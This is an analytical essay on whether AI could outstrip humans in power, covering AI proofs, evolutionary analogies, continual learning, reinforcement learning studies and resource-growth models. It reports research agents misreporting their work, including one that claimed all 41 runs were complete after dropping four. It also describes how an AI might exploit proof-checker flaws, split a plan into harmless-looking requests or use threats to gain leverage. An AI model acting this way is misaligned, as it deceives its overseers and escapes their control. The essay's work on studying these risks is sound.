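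Some of that length may be avoidable. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length for a reader who knows a shared library of concepts. If an AI repeats a pattern a thousand times without naming it, someone can define the pattern once and shorten the proof. Letovsky asks whether an opaque proof might therefore have an equivalent that people can follow. Many probably do, but not every important proof is guaranteed to have a short version.

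Many mathematicians worry that nobody will do this work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Traditionally, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying a major solution until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to produce "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

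The declaration has critics. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they hadn't fully understood, and he sees machine-made proofs as another tool for them.

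Nguyen is right that people can use results they don't understand. An engineer can run a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. But the medallists' concern matters more for the balance of power, because people who use results without understanding them depend on whoever supplies further results.

### Checking a proof and judging a plan

A valid proof establishes its conclusion whatever its author's motives, so people can accept one from an AI they don't trust. But the checking can fail. Gasarch notes that someone may translate the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean checks a different statement from the one intended. Lean has also had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining flaws. As of November 20, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed a retraction and none with one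 had, although the systems that produced them were trying to prove theorems rather than deceive the checker.

A person can check a proof flawlessly and still not understand why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript until every step seemed right. When Fortnow began to present the details, the adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none.

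No tool can check strategies the way Lean checks proofs. Suppose an AI recommends that a company buy a competitor, and proves that the purchase maximises profit in a model of the market. People could check the proof, but they still wouldn't know whether the model matches the real market or whether the AI deliberately left out something important. Barak and Edelman themselves say that nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. That would be too late to stop a hostile one.

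Persuasion is harder still to check, because a skilled persuader changes the judgement that people would use to check it. A board member who finds an AI's case convincing may have heard a good argument or a manipulative one, and the two may feel the same. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, pointing out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But adults, unlike dogs, can follow arguments, so a clever argument can mislead them.

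But people can sometimes stop a plan without understanding all of it. Hanson's general knowledge of minds helps here, because almost any ambitious plan needs money, computing power or access to other people's systems. A company that cannot follow an AI's reasoning can still notice that the AI is asking for control of the company's accounts, and refuse. This protection is weaker if the AI can divide its plan into requests that each look harmless.

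## The evolutionary record and what training on human knowledge changes

Much of humans' power over chimpanzees comes from cumulative culture, which AI systems absorb in training. Whether AI could make a similar jump ahead of people therefore depends on why the human jump was so large and whether AI could still make a gain of the same kind.

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the training that made it behave well stops working. He compares this to humans, who reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering. Quintin Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

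### Learning that death erases

Most animals learn throughout their lives, and nearly everything they learn dies with them. Their young inherit genes that natural selection has changed only slightly. In Pope's rough estimate of this loss, even a brain that makes only two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

Culture passes some of this learning to the next generation. If it passes on one ten-thousandth, that is still about 120,000 updates per step of evolution, which Pope rounds to 100,000. On this account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly, but this made little difference until people could hand on what they knew. Then learning that had always been lost began to accumulate. The calculation rests on a guess that one brain update makes as much progress as one step of evolution. Even if that guess is wrong by a factor of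 100, culture is still 1,000 times faster than evolution.

Developers put most of their computing into one large training run, and the model learns from human writing from the start. To copy evolution's wastefulness, they would have to repeatedly train a model, delete it, adjust the training program slightly and begin again from nothing. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, so it didn't need a long series of full-size trials. Pope also describes a training method that spent 10 to 40 times more computing on an inner learner than on the outer process that shaped it. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

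Developers do discard earlier training, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more computing than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest, so reusing their training would add little.

Pope concludes that AI has already had the gain that culture gave humans, and that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. AI could still progress quickly by other routes, such as doing AI research or gathering new data, for instance by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can. Pope expects neither route to speed up learning as abruptly as culture did.

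If Pope is right, the chimpanzee argument is wrong about what made humans powerful. A slight gain in intelligence may have been necessary, but most of the power came from no longer losing what each generation learned. An AI would not get that benefit a second time merely by being slightly smarter.

### What evolution selected for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to distrust the comparison. Natural selection made chimpanzees good at living as chimpanzees. It hardly selected them for designing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at those things. Evolution cannot select a trait for benefits that will arrive thousands of generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains little from teaching others.

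Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. Features that nobody is trying to improve can still change very quickly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this point. Yudkowsky objected that we can learn something about minds from the jump in human abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a limited number of genes to an ape that was good at ape tasks, and the result could eventually build a nuclear power plant. He concluded that some small design changes must bring many abilities at once. Christiano's argument might explain why evolution took so long to find such a change, but in Yudkowsky's view it gives no positive reason to think developers will approach one gradually.

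*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes a landscape in which each location is a possible design and the height is that design's intelligence. Evolution moves across this landscape in short steps. If short steps produced a sudden gain, the landscape probably has cliffs, and AI developers could run into them too. The evolutionary record also fits a commenter's alternative reading, that evolution began selecting for intelligence late and then made quick but steady progress.

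Christiano's argument is well supported for abilities that developers measure and sell, such as programming. But his reasoning also implies that abilities nobody selects for can improve suddenly. A company that trains a model to write better software may find that the model is suddenly much better at breaking into networks too. Companies also have little reason to sell some of the abilities that matter most for power.

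### Changes that developers could miss

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), gave Christiano's case its usual name, the "changing selection pressures argument", and divided it into two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. He called both figures very rough.

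Ngo questions whether culture is much use to an animal that copies badly, such as a chimpanzee. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth copying. At 95 percent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 percent at the hundredth. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make a technique last long enough for others to improve it. If this happened to human ancestors, the jump came from the way culture works, and it might have been abrupt even if evolution had selected for culture all along.

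AI developers can also overlook things. Much of the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. An oversight may also matter more the longer it lasts, because computing keeps getting cheaper. When someone tries the neglected idea, they can use far more computing than its first proponents could have. This holds if ideas and computing multiply each other's effects. If computing can substitute for ideas, its steady growth should smooth out jumps in progress. Ngo leans towards the view that they now multiply, but is very uncertain.

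Even developers who know what ability they want may be unable to train for it. They might reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over, which would leave them in much the same position as evolution.

In a footnote, Ngo gives a good reason to expect steady progress anyway. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, but people can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks, so the system is useful long before it is complete. This supports the case for people with AI tools, who get most of the benefit early. But even if an AI's usefulness grows steadily, its dependence on people can change suddenly. Suppose an AI does nine of the ten steps in running a factory and a person does the tenth. When the AI learns the last step, the factory's output may rise only a little, but the AI no longer needs the person.

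### How culture began

Jan Kulveit thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit points out that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If so much could already pass between generations, it would be strange for evolution to have left a huge gain from such transmission unused.

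Pope answers that these older channels were already full. They gave each generation a fixed head start but could not carry a growing stock of knowledge. Kulveit denies that they were full. Pope's argument is stronger in one respect, since beavers have not built better and better dams over a thousand generations. But it does not explain why human culture accumulates when other kinds do not.

Kulveit lists several candidates. Fire let people spend less energy on digestion, and better coordination let groups do what individuals could not. Symbolic language may have worked like new software that let people send more information through the same channel. Kulveit compares it to a modem, which lets an old telephone line carry much more data.

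To show why the difference matters, Kulveit imagines a world where repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises an animal's fitness by 50 percent. A species could be able to pass on 128 bits for millions of years before finding the right string. Progress would then be sudden, and nobody could predict it from how much information the species could pass on. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out that something like this happened.

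Studying living people won't settle the matter, because human genes have had roughly 10,000 generations to adapt to culture. Children are now exceptionally good at learning from others, but that may be as much a result of culture as a cause of it. Similarly, the tameness of chihuahuas is not evidence that their wolf ancestors had a latent tameness.

A commenter on Kulveit's post adds that farming began independently in six places. Six separate peoples are unlikely to have found the same rare idea by luck alone. Their circumstances, perhaps denser populations or a warmer climate, probably made farming worthwhile. But all six already had language, so their example is weak evidence about how cumulative culture started.

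### What a single case can prove

Pope's conclusion that evolution is irrelevant to AI depends on confidently explaining the jump in human abilities, and Kulveit is right that nobody can. The lack of an explanation also weakens the chimpanzee argument, which relies on the human case to show how much power a given gain in intelligence brings.

The human case shows that a small biological change can lead to an enormous gap in power. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof of this, but he agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to how a particular kind of AI training will behave.

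A single comparison between chimpanzees and living humans can't show how fast power grows with brain size. If each species' power is plotted against its average brain volume, a straight line fits the two points, but so does a curve that keeps getting steeper, or a single step that rises somewhere between them and then stays flat. For a brain somewhat larger than today's human average, the line predicts somewhat more power, the curve predicts a great deal more, and the step predicts no change. Pleistocene humans had larger brains and far less power, so the plot would also need to include culture, which makes the relationship even harder to determine from two species.

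The speed of the jump is just as uncertain. It took about 6 million years counting from the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, 300,000 counting from the first modern humans, and 12,000 counting from the start of farming. The longest of these is 500 times the shortest, and none converts into years of AI development.

### The delay that AI skips

An AI system learns from the written results of thousands of years of discovery in a training run that lasts months. A modestly superhuman AI could therefore use existing law, software and engineering from its first day, without the long delay early humans faced before their ability turned into power. That removes a long period in which people might otherwise have noticed the danger and reacted.

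But people have this knowledge too. Chimpanzees cannot read a chemistry textbook, but a person facing an AI can read the same textbook the AI learned from, or ask another AI to explain it. A model holds more of the written record than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and it may connect findings from specialists who never read each other's work. However, to gain a lead like the one humans have over chimpanzees, it would need a large stock of knowledge that people lack, and to build that up it would have to retain what it discovers. Experiments can test whether learning from human data keeps an AI near the human level.

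### Continual learning as a second release

In this respect, deployed AI systems have resembled Pope's animals. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares these systems to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A language model's long-term knowledge is in its weights. Its short-term memory is the context window, the text it can use at one time. A window of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) holds about as much as a 300-page book. A model can pick up a new notation or a company's programming style from a few examples in that window, but its weights stay the same, so it loses what it learned when the session ends.

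Kulveit makes the same complaint about GPT-4, which could learn something in one chat and know nothing of it in the next. So Pope's claim that AI has already taken the gain from culture is only partly true. AI systems inherit what humans have learned, but they lose much of what they learn themselves. *Continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old knowledge, would change that. There is a growing sense that it is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind humans, according to Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*

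To work around the problem, developers have built agents that keep notes, search stored documents and summarise long sessions before the context window fills up. *When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes could supply much of the information a model needs. But notes may not make a model more intelligent, just as reading a violinist's practice diary doesn't give someone the ability to play.

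Companies also use an agent's mistakes to improve it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026) reports that most failures end up as support tickets, edited instructions or isolated debugging sessions. Some firms now turn failures into tests, corrected memories or training data, and check that fixing one case hasn't broken others. So some of what AI systems learn on the job already survives, though much of it depends on people to carry it over.

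Changing the weights during use would be a more direct solution. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds a memory module that adjusts its own weights to store surprising information, while older memories gradually fade. Hope, a later design by the same researchers, has parts that update at different speeds, so fast parts can capture new information and slow parts can preserve it. The researchers tested the idea by having models learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. Ordinary models lost most of their Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

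These experiments used models with at most about 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model could learn in this way at the start of 2026. One obstacle is cost, because a provider saves money by running many customers' requests through one set of weights, and it can't do that if each customer's copy has learned different things.

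Pope's method gives a rough idea of how large the release might be. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much computing to run a model as to train it, and currently keeps none of what the model learns in use. Keeping all of it would multiply the total learning by 11, compared with the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimates for human culture. This measure is crude, because a model could learn things in a week inside a company that nobody has written down. But developers already save part of what their systems learn, which makes the remaining gain smaller.

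Byrnes argues that such a calculation misses the main effect. Progress depends on producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit, and Byrnes thinks Pope accounts only for the production and sharing. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data, and they could do the same the next month. If AI systems could do this in every field, the gain would keep growing instead of ending once they had used up a backlog.

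A system that learns permanently has to select which ideas to keep, because storing its mistakes will make it worse. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do this by testing whether proofs are valid. Byrnes noted in early 2025 that AI systems had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by themselves, and they have since proved several. In strategy or law, an AI would need to judge its own ideas well. Lasting learning would therefore probably help first where feedback is quick and clear, as in breaking into computer networks, where an intruder finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

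Continual learning would also make it harder for people to know what an AI can do. Government institutes now test a fixed model, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, and their results hold until the developer's next update. If a model learned during use, one that passed in March might have new abilities by June. An AI that was modestly superhuman when tested might later exceed that level, especially if its copies could pool what they learned.

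People with AI tools could benefit too. A hospital's AI could learn how its wards work, and a bank's could remember every fraud it had seen. A gap like the one between species would be more likely if one system kept learning privately for a long time while everyone else's systems stayed fixed.

Byrnes illustrates that danger with a fictional designer named Ev, who creates humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find cities, contraceptives and video games. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes that the risk comes from learning without close supervision. Developers don't have to stay away as long as Ev did. They can limit how much a system learns between tests, though each pause gives a less careful competitor time to catch up.

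## Experiments on whether human data limits what AI can do

Learning from human writing gives an AI system a large head start, but it might also keep the system near the human level. A model trained only to predict what people would write next isn't trained to write anything better. If that limit were firm, no AI would get far enough ahead of people for the chimpanzee argument to matter.

### What copying can achieve

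Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when an imitator can outdo the people it copies. They imagine several experts who each answer an equal share of the questions in the training data, and a learner that reproduces their mix of answers exactly. If each answer is scored, the learner's average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

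The learner can get past this limit by copying less faithfully. A language model gives each possible next word or chess move a probability, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how it picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one, in effect taking a vote among the people in the data. If 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six bad moves, a model that has learned these frequencies exactly will play the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time near 0.

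In the experiment, each chess model learned only from Lichess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, depending on the model. The models predicted the written record of a game one character at a time, with no board or rules as input. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of roughly 1,500. A player rated 1,500 has an expected score of more than 90 percent against one rated 1,000.

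The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough. A 1,000-rated player plays somewhat like a 1,500-rated player who makes random blunders, and a majority vote removes random blunders. But 1,500-rated players seem to share many of their weaknesses. If 60 percent of them would make the same mistake in a position, a majority vote selects that mistake every time.

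Averaging could still produce a modestly superhuman AI, one better than any single person across many fields, because it would combine the strengths of specialists and drop their individual mistakes. But averaging would not take an AI beyond what the best people already know how to do. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

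### Learning from results

In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with only the rules, played against itself and adjusted its play according to who won. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on games between strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning.

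Go is unusually well suited to this method. A computer can play millions of games, and when a program plays itself one side always wins, so even a beginner gets useful feedback from every game. A beginner who attempts a hard mathematics problem may fail every time and get no such feedback.

Developers apply the same idea to language models through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A *base model*, which has learned from human text, tries many tasks several times each. A program checks the results, for example by comparing a sum with its known answer or running tests on code. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

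In a common version of the method, the weight of each attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 8 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a blind spot of the method, because the model would learn most from the hardest problems. It also means that human data still limits the model, which can only build on solutions it sometimes finds by chance, and which ones it finds depends on what it learned from people.

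### New abilities or better use of old ones

In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this training adds abilities at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts.

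Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some rare ones. Learning from a stronger teacher model, by contrast, did add new solutions.

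*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that a model can gain new abilities by getting better at small tasks and chaining them together. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 95 percent, it solves the whole problem 36 percent of the time. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to call an ability new when the model could already do every step but almost never produced the full solution.

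Work from 2026 partly supports each side. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model on 120 problems from a hard American school competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt success rate from 10 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its choice of word with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model start its answer with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

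The experiment suggests that most of the skill was already in the base model, but the training also mattered. Each borrowed word changes what the base model writes next, and the answers were nearly twice as long as its usual ones. A few decisions, such as whether to go back and check a case, can matter more than all the routine steps between them.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past the blind spot. They looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher model's solutions to a few of them, and then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. So training can extend what a model can solve, though these models needed the teacher's solutions.

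Both sides are arguing about whether a model can go beyond its base model, which is a different question from whether it can go beyond humans. A base model is trained on far more text than any mathematician has read, and if it makes a thousand attempts at an open problem, one may combine ideas in a way no person has tried. With a reliable way to pick out the correct attempt, even a model that fits Yue and colleagues' description could solve a problem that no person has solved.

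### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems directly test whether human data sets a limit, because there is no human solution to copy. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks. One could still say that the model drew on very wide reading to combine things people had already worked out.

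That description fits the Unique Games proof of October 2026 less well. The conjecture is about satisfying many constraints at once. For example, every town on a map must have one of several colours, and each road has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell maps where some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules from maps where no colouring obeys more than 1 percent. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

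Proofs in this field often depend on a *code*, which turns a short message into a long string so redundant that someone can detect cheating by reading a few places in it. The standard one, the long code, records the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message. The AI's proof uses neither the long code nor a more compact relative called the short code. Moshkovitz called its code "completely new" in the messages that Aaronson published. She suspects that a more natural code that people already know may also work. Even if it does, the AI found a route that specialists had not found in more than twenty years of work.

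Another result in the same release answered a 2007 question from Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg about whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its qubits if it had the right classical lookup table for that operation. The AI proved that it could, although Aaronson says most researchers expected the opposite. A system that only reproduced experts' views would have leaned towards the wrong answer.

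Human work still mattered a lot. People had posed these questions, and the Unique Games paper draws heavily on earlier research. The field was also moving without AI. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that the manuscripts came from an unreleased internal model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from reinforcement learning and how much from a long search. In either case, human data does not limit AI to the human level in mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes proofs of the same autumn also indicate.

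### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the CRUX evaluation, which took its questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One asked how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

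The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their judgement was much worse. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. When AI reviewers found basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

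Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in a larger study, *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers on 15 such proposals. None of the papers met every condition, and 114 had a problem of honesty or reliability, such as a claim about work the agent never did. One agent left four planned runs out of its schedule, checked its progress against that schedule, and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

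GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and failed any that missed a single condition. In 128 papers, a required file or record was missing or inadequate, which may reflect carelessness more than scientific ability, but 83 papers also missed the scientific targets. The strongest agent, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, met 84 percent of the conditions specific to each project, compared with 60 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 percent of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of the 15 projects.

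These failures don't look like a limit set by human data. Such a limit would stop the best agents from improving once their papers were about as good as an expert's, but these agents are still below that level and getting better. A shortage of feedback seems a more likely cause, because no program can check whether a research direction is promising. Agents may also learn little from scientific papers about when to give up on an idea, because researchers seldom publish the attempts they abandon. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because OpenAI's proofs came from an unreleased model that may be stronger than any of the agents in these two studies.

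Feedback could become easier to get. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards, much as they now use proof checkers. In the CRUX runs, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may have been rejecting everything.

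### Models that know nothing recent

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. With that cut-off, the theory can't be in the model's training data, and researchers can compare the model's ideas with what scientists later found.

Some developers have started to build models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text written before 1931. Its developers propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper defining computable numbers. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes another model, trained on text written before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about the photoelectric effect, radioactive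 decay and other observations that the physics of the time could not explain.

Explaining why an old theory fails is a smaller achievement than inventing its replacement. The developer of GPT-1900 also gave the model a large hint by choosing observations already known to have overturned the old theories, whereas physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and did not know which ones would do so. A failure would be hard to interpret too, because these models are small and much less text survives from before 1900 than today's leading models learn from. Modern introductions and notes in old books can also reveal the answer. No model is known to have passed Hassabis's test.

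The Unique Games proof met the same basic requirement, since nobody had written the answer down. But Subhash Khot had already stated the conjecture, and the AI had to prove it. In 1911 no one had suggested that gravity is the curvature of space and time, so a model would have to come up with the theory and work out its consequences. It could check some of its work against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turns faster than Isaac Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. General relativity gives the right figure, but so did rival explanations, including an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, and choosing among them took more observations and good judgement.

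AI can start from human data and go beyond it when there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. On problems where telling them apart takes judgement, the agents tested in 2026 were still worse than good human researchers, and the experiments don't show how far AI could surpass those researchers.

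## Models of how a capability lead trades against resources and time

Even if AI surpasses the best human researchers, people will start with nearly all the money, land and equipment. Simple models can show how large AI's lead would have to be, or how long it would have to last, to make up for that. The inputs below are round numbers, so the results are illustrations and not forecasts.

### Copying a rival's strategy

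Suppose that AI with goals people don't share controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asks when people could expect to keep their 99 percent in the long run. If they divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and every group uses the AI's strategy, then each of the 100 players should end up with the same amount on average, provided nothing else distinguishes them. More generally, a majority with a share *s* should expect to keep *s* if it can divide exactly into groups the size of its rival.

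Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence over the future, an equally well-resourced group of people has an equivalent one. "Stealing" here means copying. If the AI makes money by trading shares, for example, people can have their own AI trade the same way and keep the profits.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* analyzes games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least that share on average if it knows the other side's strategy. With *k* = 4, a coalition of 75 players out of 100 splits into three groups of 25 that each copy the 25 opponents, so each of the four groups expects a quarter of the total. For coalition sizes between these fractions,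 the guarantee is weaker, and a commenter points out that a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half.

A large majority can sometimes win more than its share. In one of Taylor's examples, everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one split the prize, so a majority that secretly agrees on a random number wins nearly all of it.

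Outside such games, the players' circumstances differ, so, for example, a company that owns a port can't copy a mining company move for move. Taylor leaves open how to translate a strategy from one setting to another.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the first, alignment, the most important. If every powerful AI that developers can build has goals of its own, building more of them doesn't help people. People could own 99 percent of the world's computers and still have no trustworthy system to carry out the strategy they want to copy. Wei Dai, another commenter, adds that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

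Several other failures arise because people have more to lose. An AI could threaten to release a plague that kills people but doesn't harm machines. A side with 1 percent of the resources could demand half by threatening to destroy the world, and a side that wants the world to survive can't make the same threat. People also want to spend most of what they have on living well. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources spends all of it on gaining influence, and people spend a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI gets about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1. Christiano expects this to be a one-time gain and notes that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

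He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to reason from. The model also leaves out a majority's option to stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. The value of that option depends on how trustworthy the majority is. One commenter on the post asks how people would come to hold 99 percent, since developers who fail at alignment and release their systems anyway might hand most resources to AI that nobody can trust.

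### Growing faster than everyone else

If an AI earned better returns than people, its share of total wealth would grow. Let *s* be its starting share and *g* the amount by which its yearly growth rate exceeds everyone else's, with continuous compounding. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's starts at *s*/(1 − *s*) and grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) in *t* years. The AI therefore owns half of total wealth after ln((1 − *s*)/*s*)/*g* years.

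Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. An AI with 0.1 percent of that would have $400 billion. If its holdings grew 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half of the world's capital after about 138 years. With a lead of 50 points, it would take about 14 years. Starting with ten times as much capital would shorten the wait to 92 years in the first case and 9 in the second. A tenfold increase in the growth lead therefore cuts the time by nine-tenths, compared with a third for a tenfold increase in starting capital.

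The formula also shows how a slight advantage could have been enough for early humans. With a growth lead of one hundredth of a percentage point a year, a species could go from 0.1 percent of some resource to half in about 69,000 years, less than a quarter of the time since modern humans appeared. Chimpanzees could do nothing about it, but people facing an AI with a small growth lead would have decades to tax it, break up its holdings or refuse to sell to it.

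A constant lead over such long periods is implausible. An investor who earns unusually high returns on $400 billion will run out of equally good investments long before reaching $200 trillion. Technology also spreads, and copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the 20th century partly because they could adopt existing technology. Davidson considers this spread the most convincing reason to doubt that the country with the best AI would outgrow the rest of the world. To prevent it, that country would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad.

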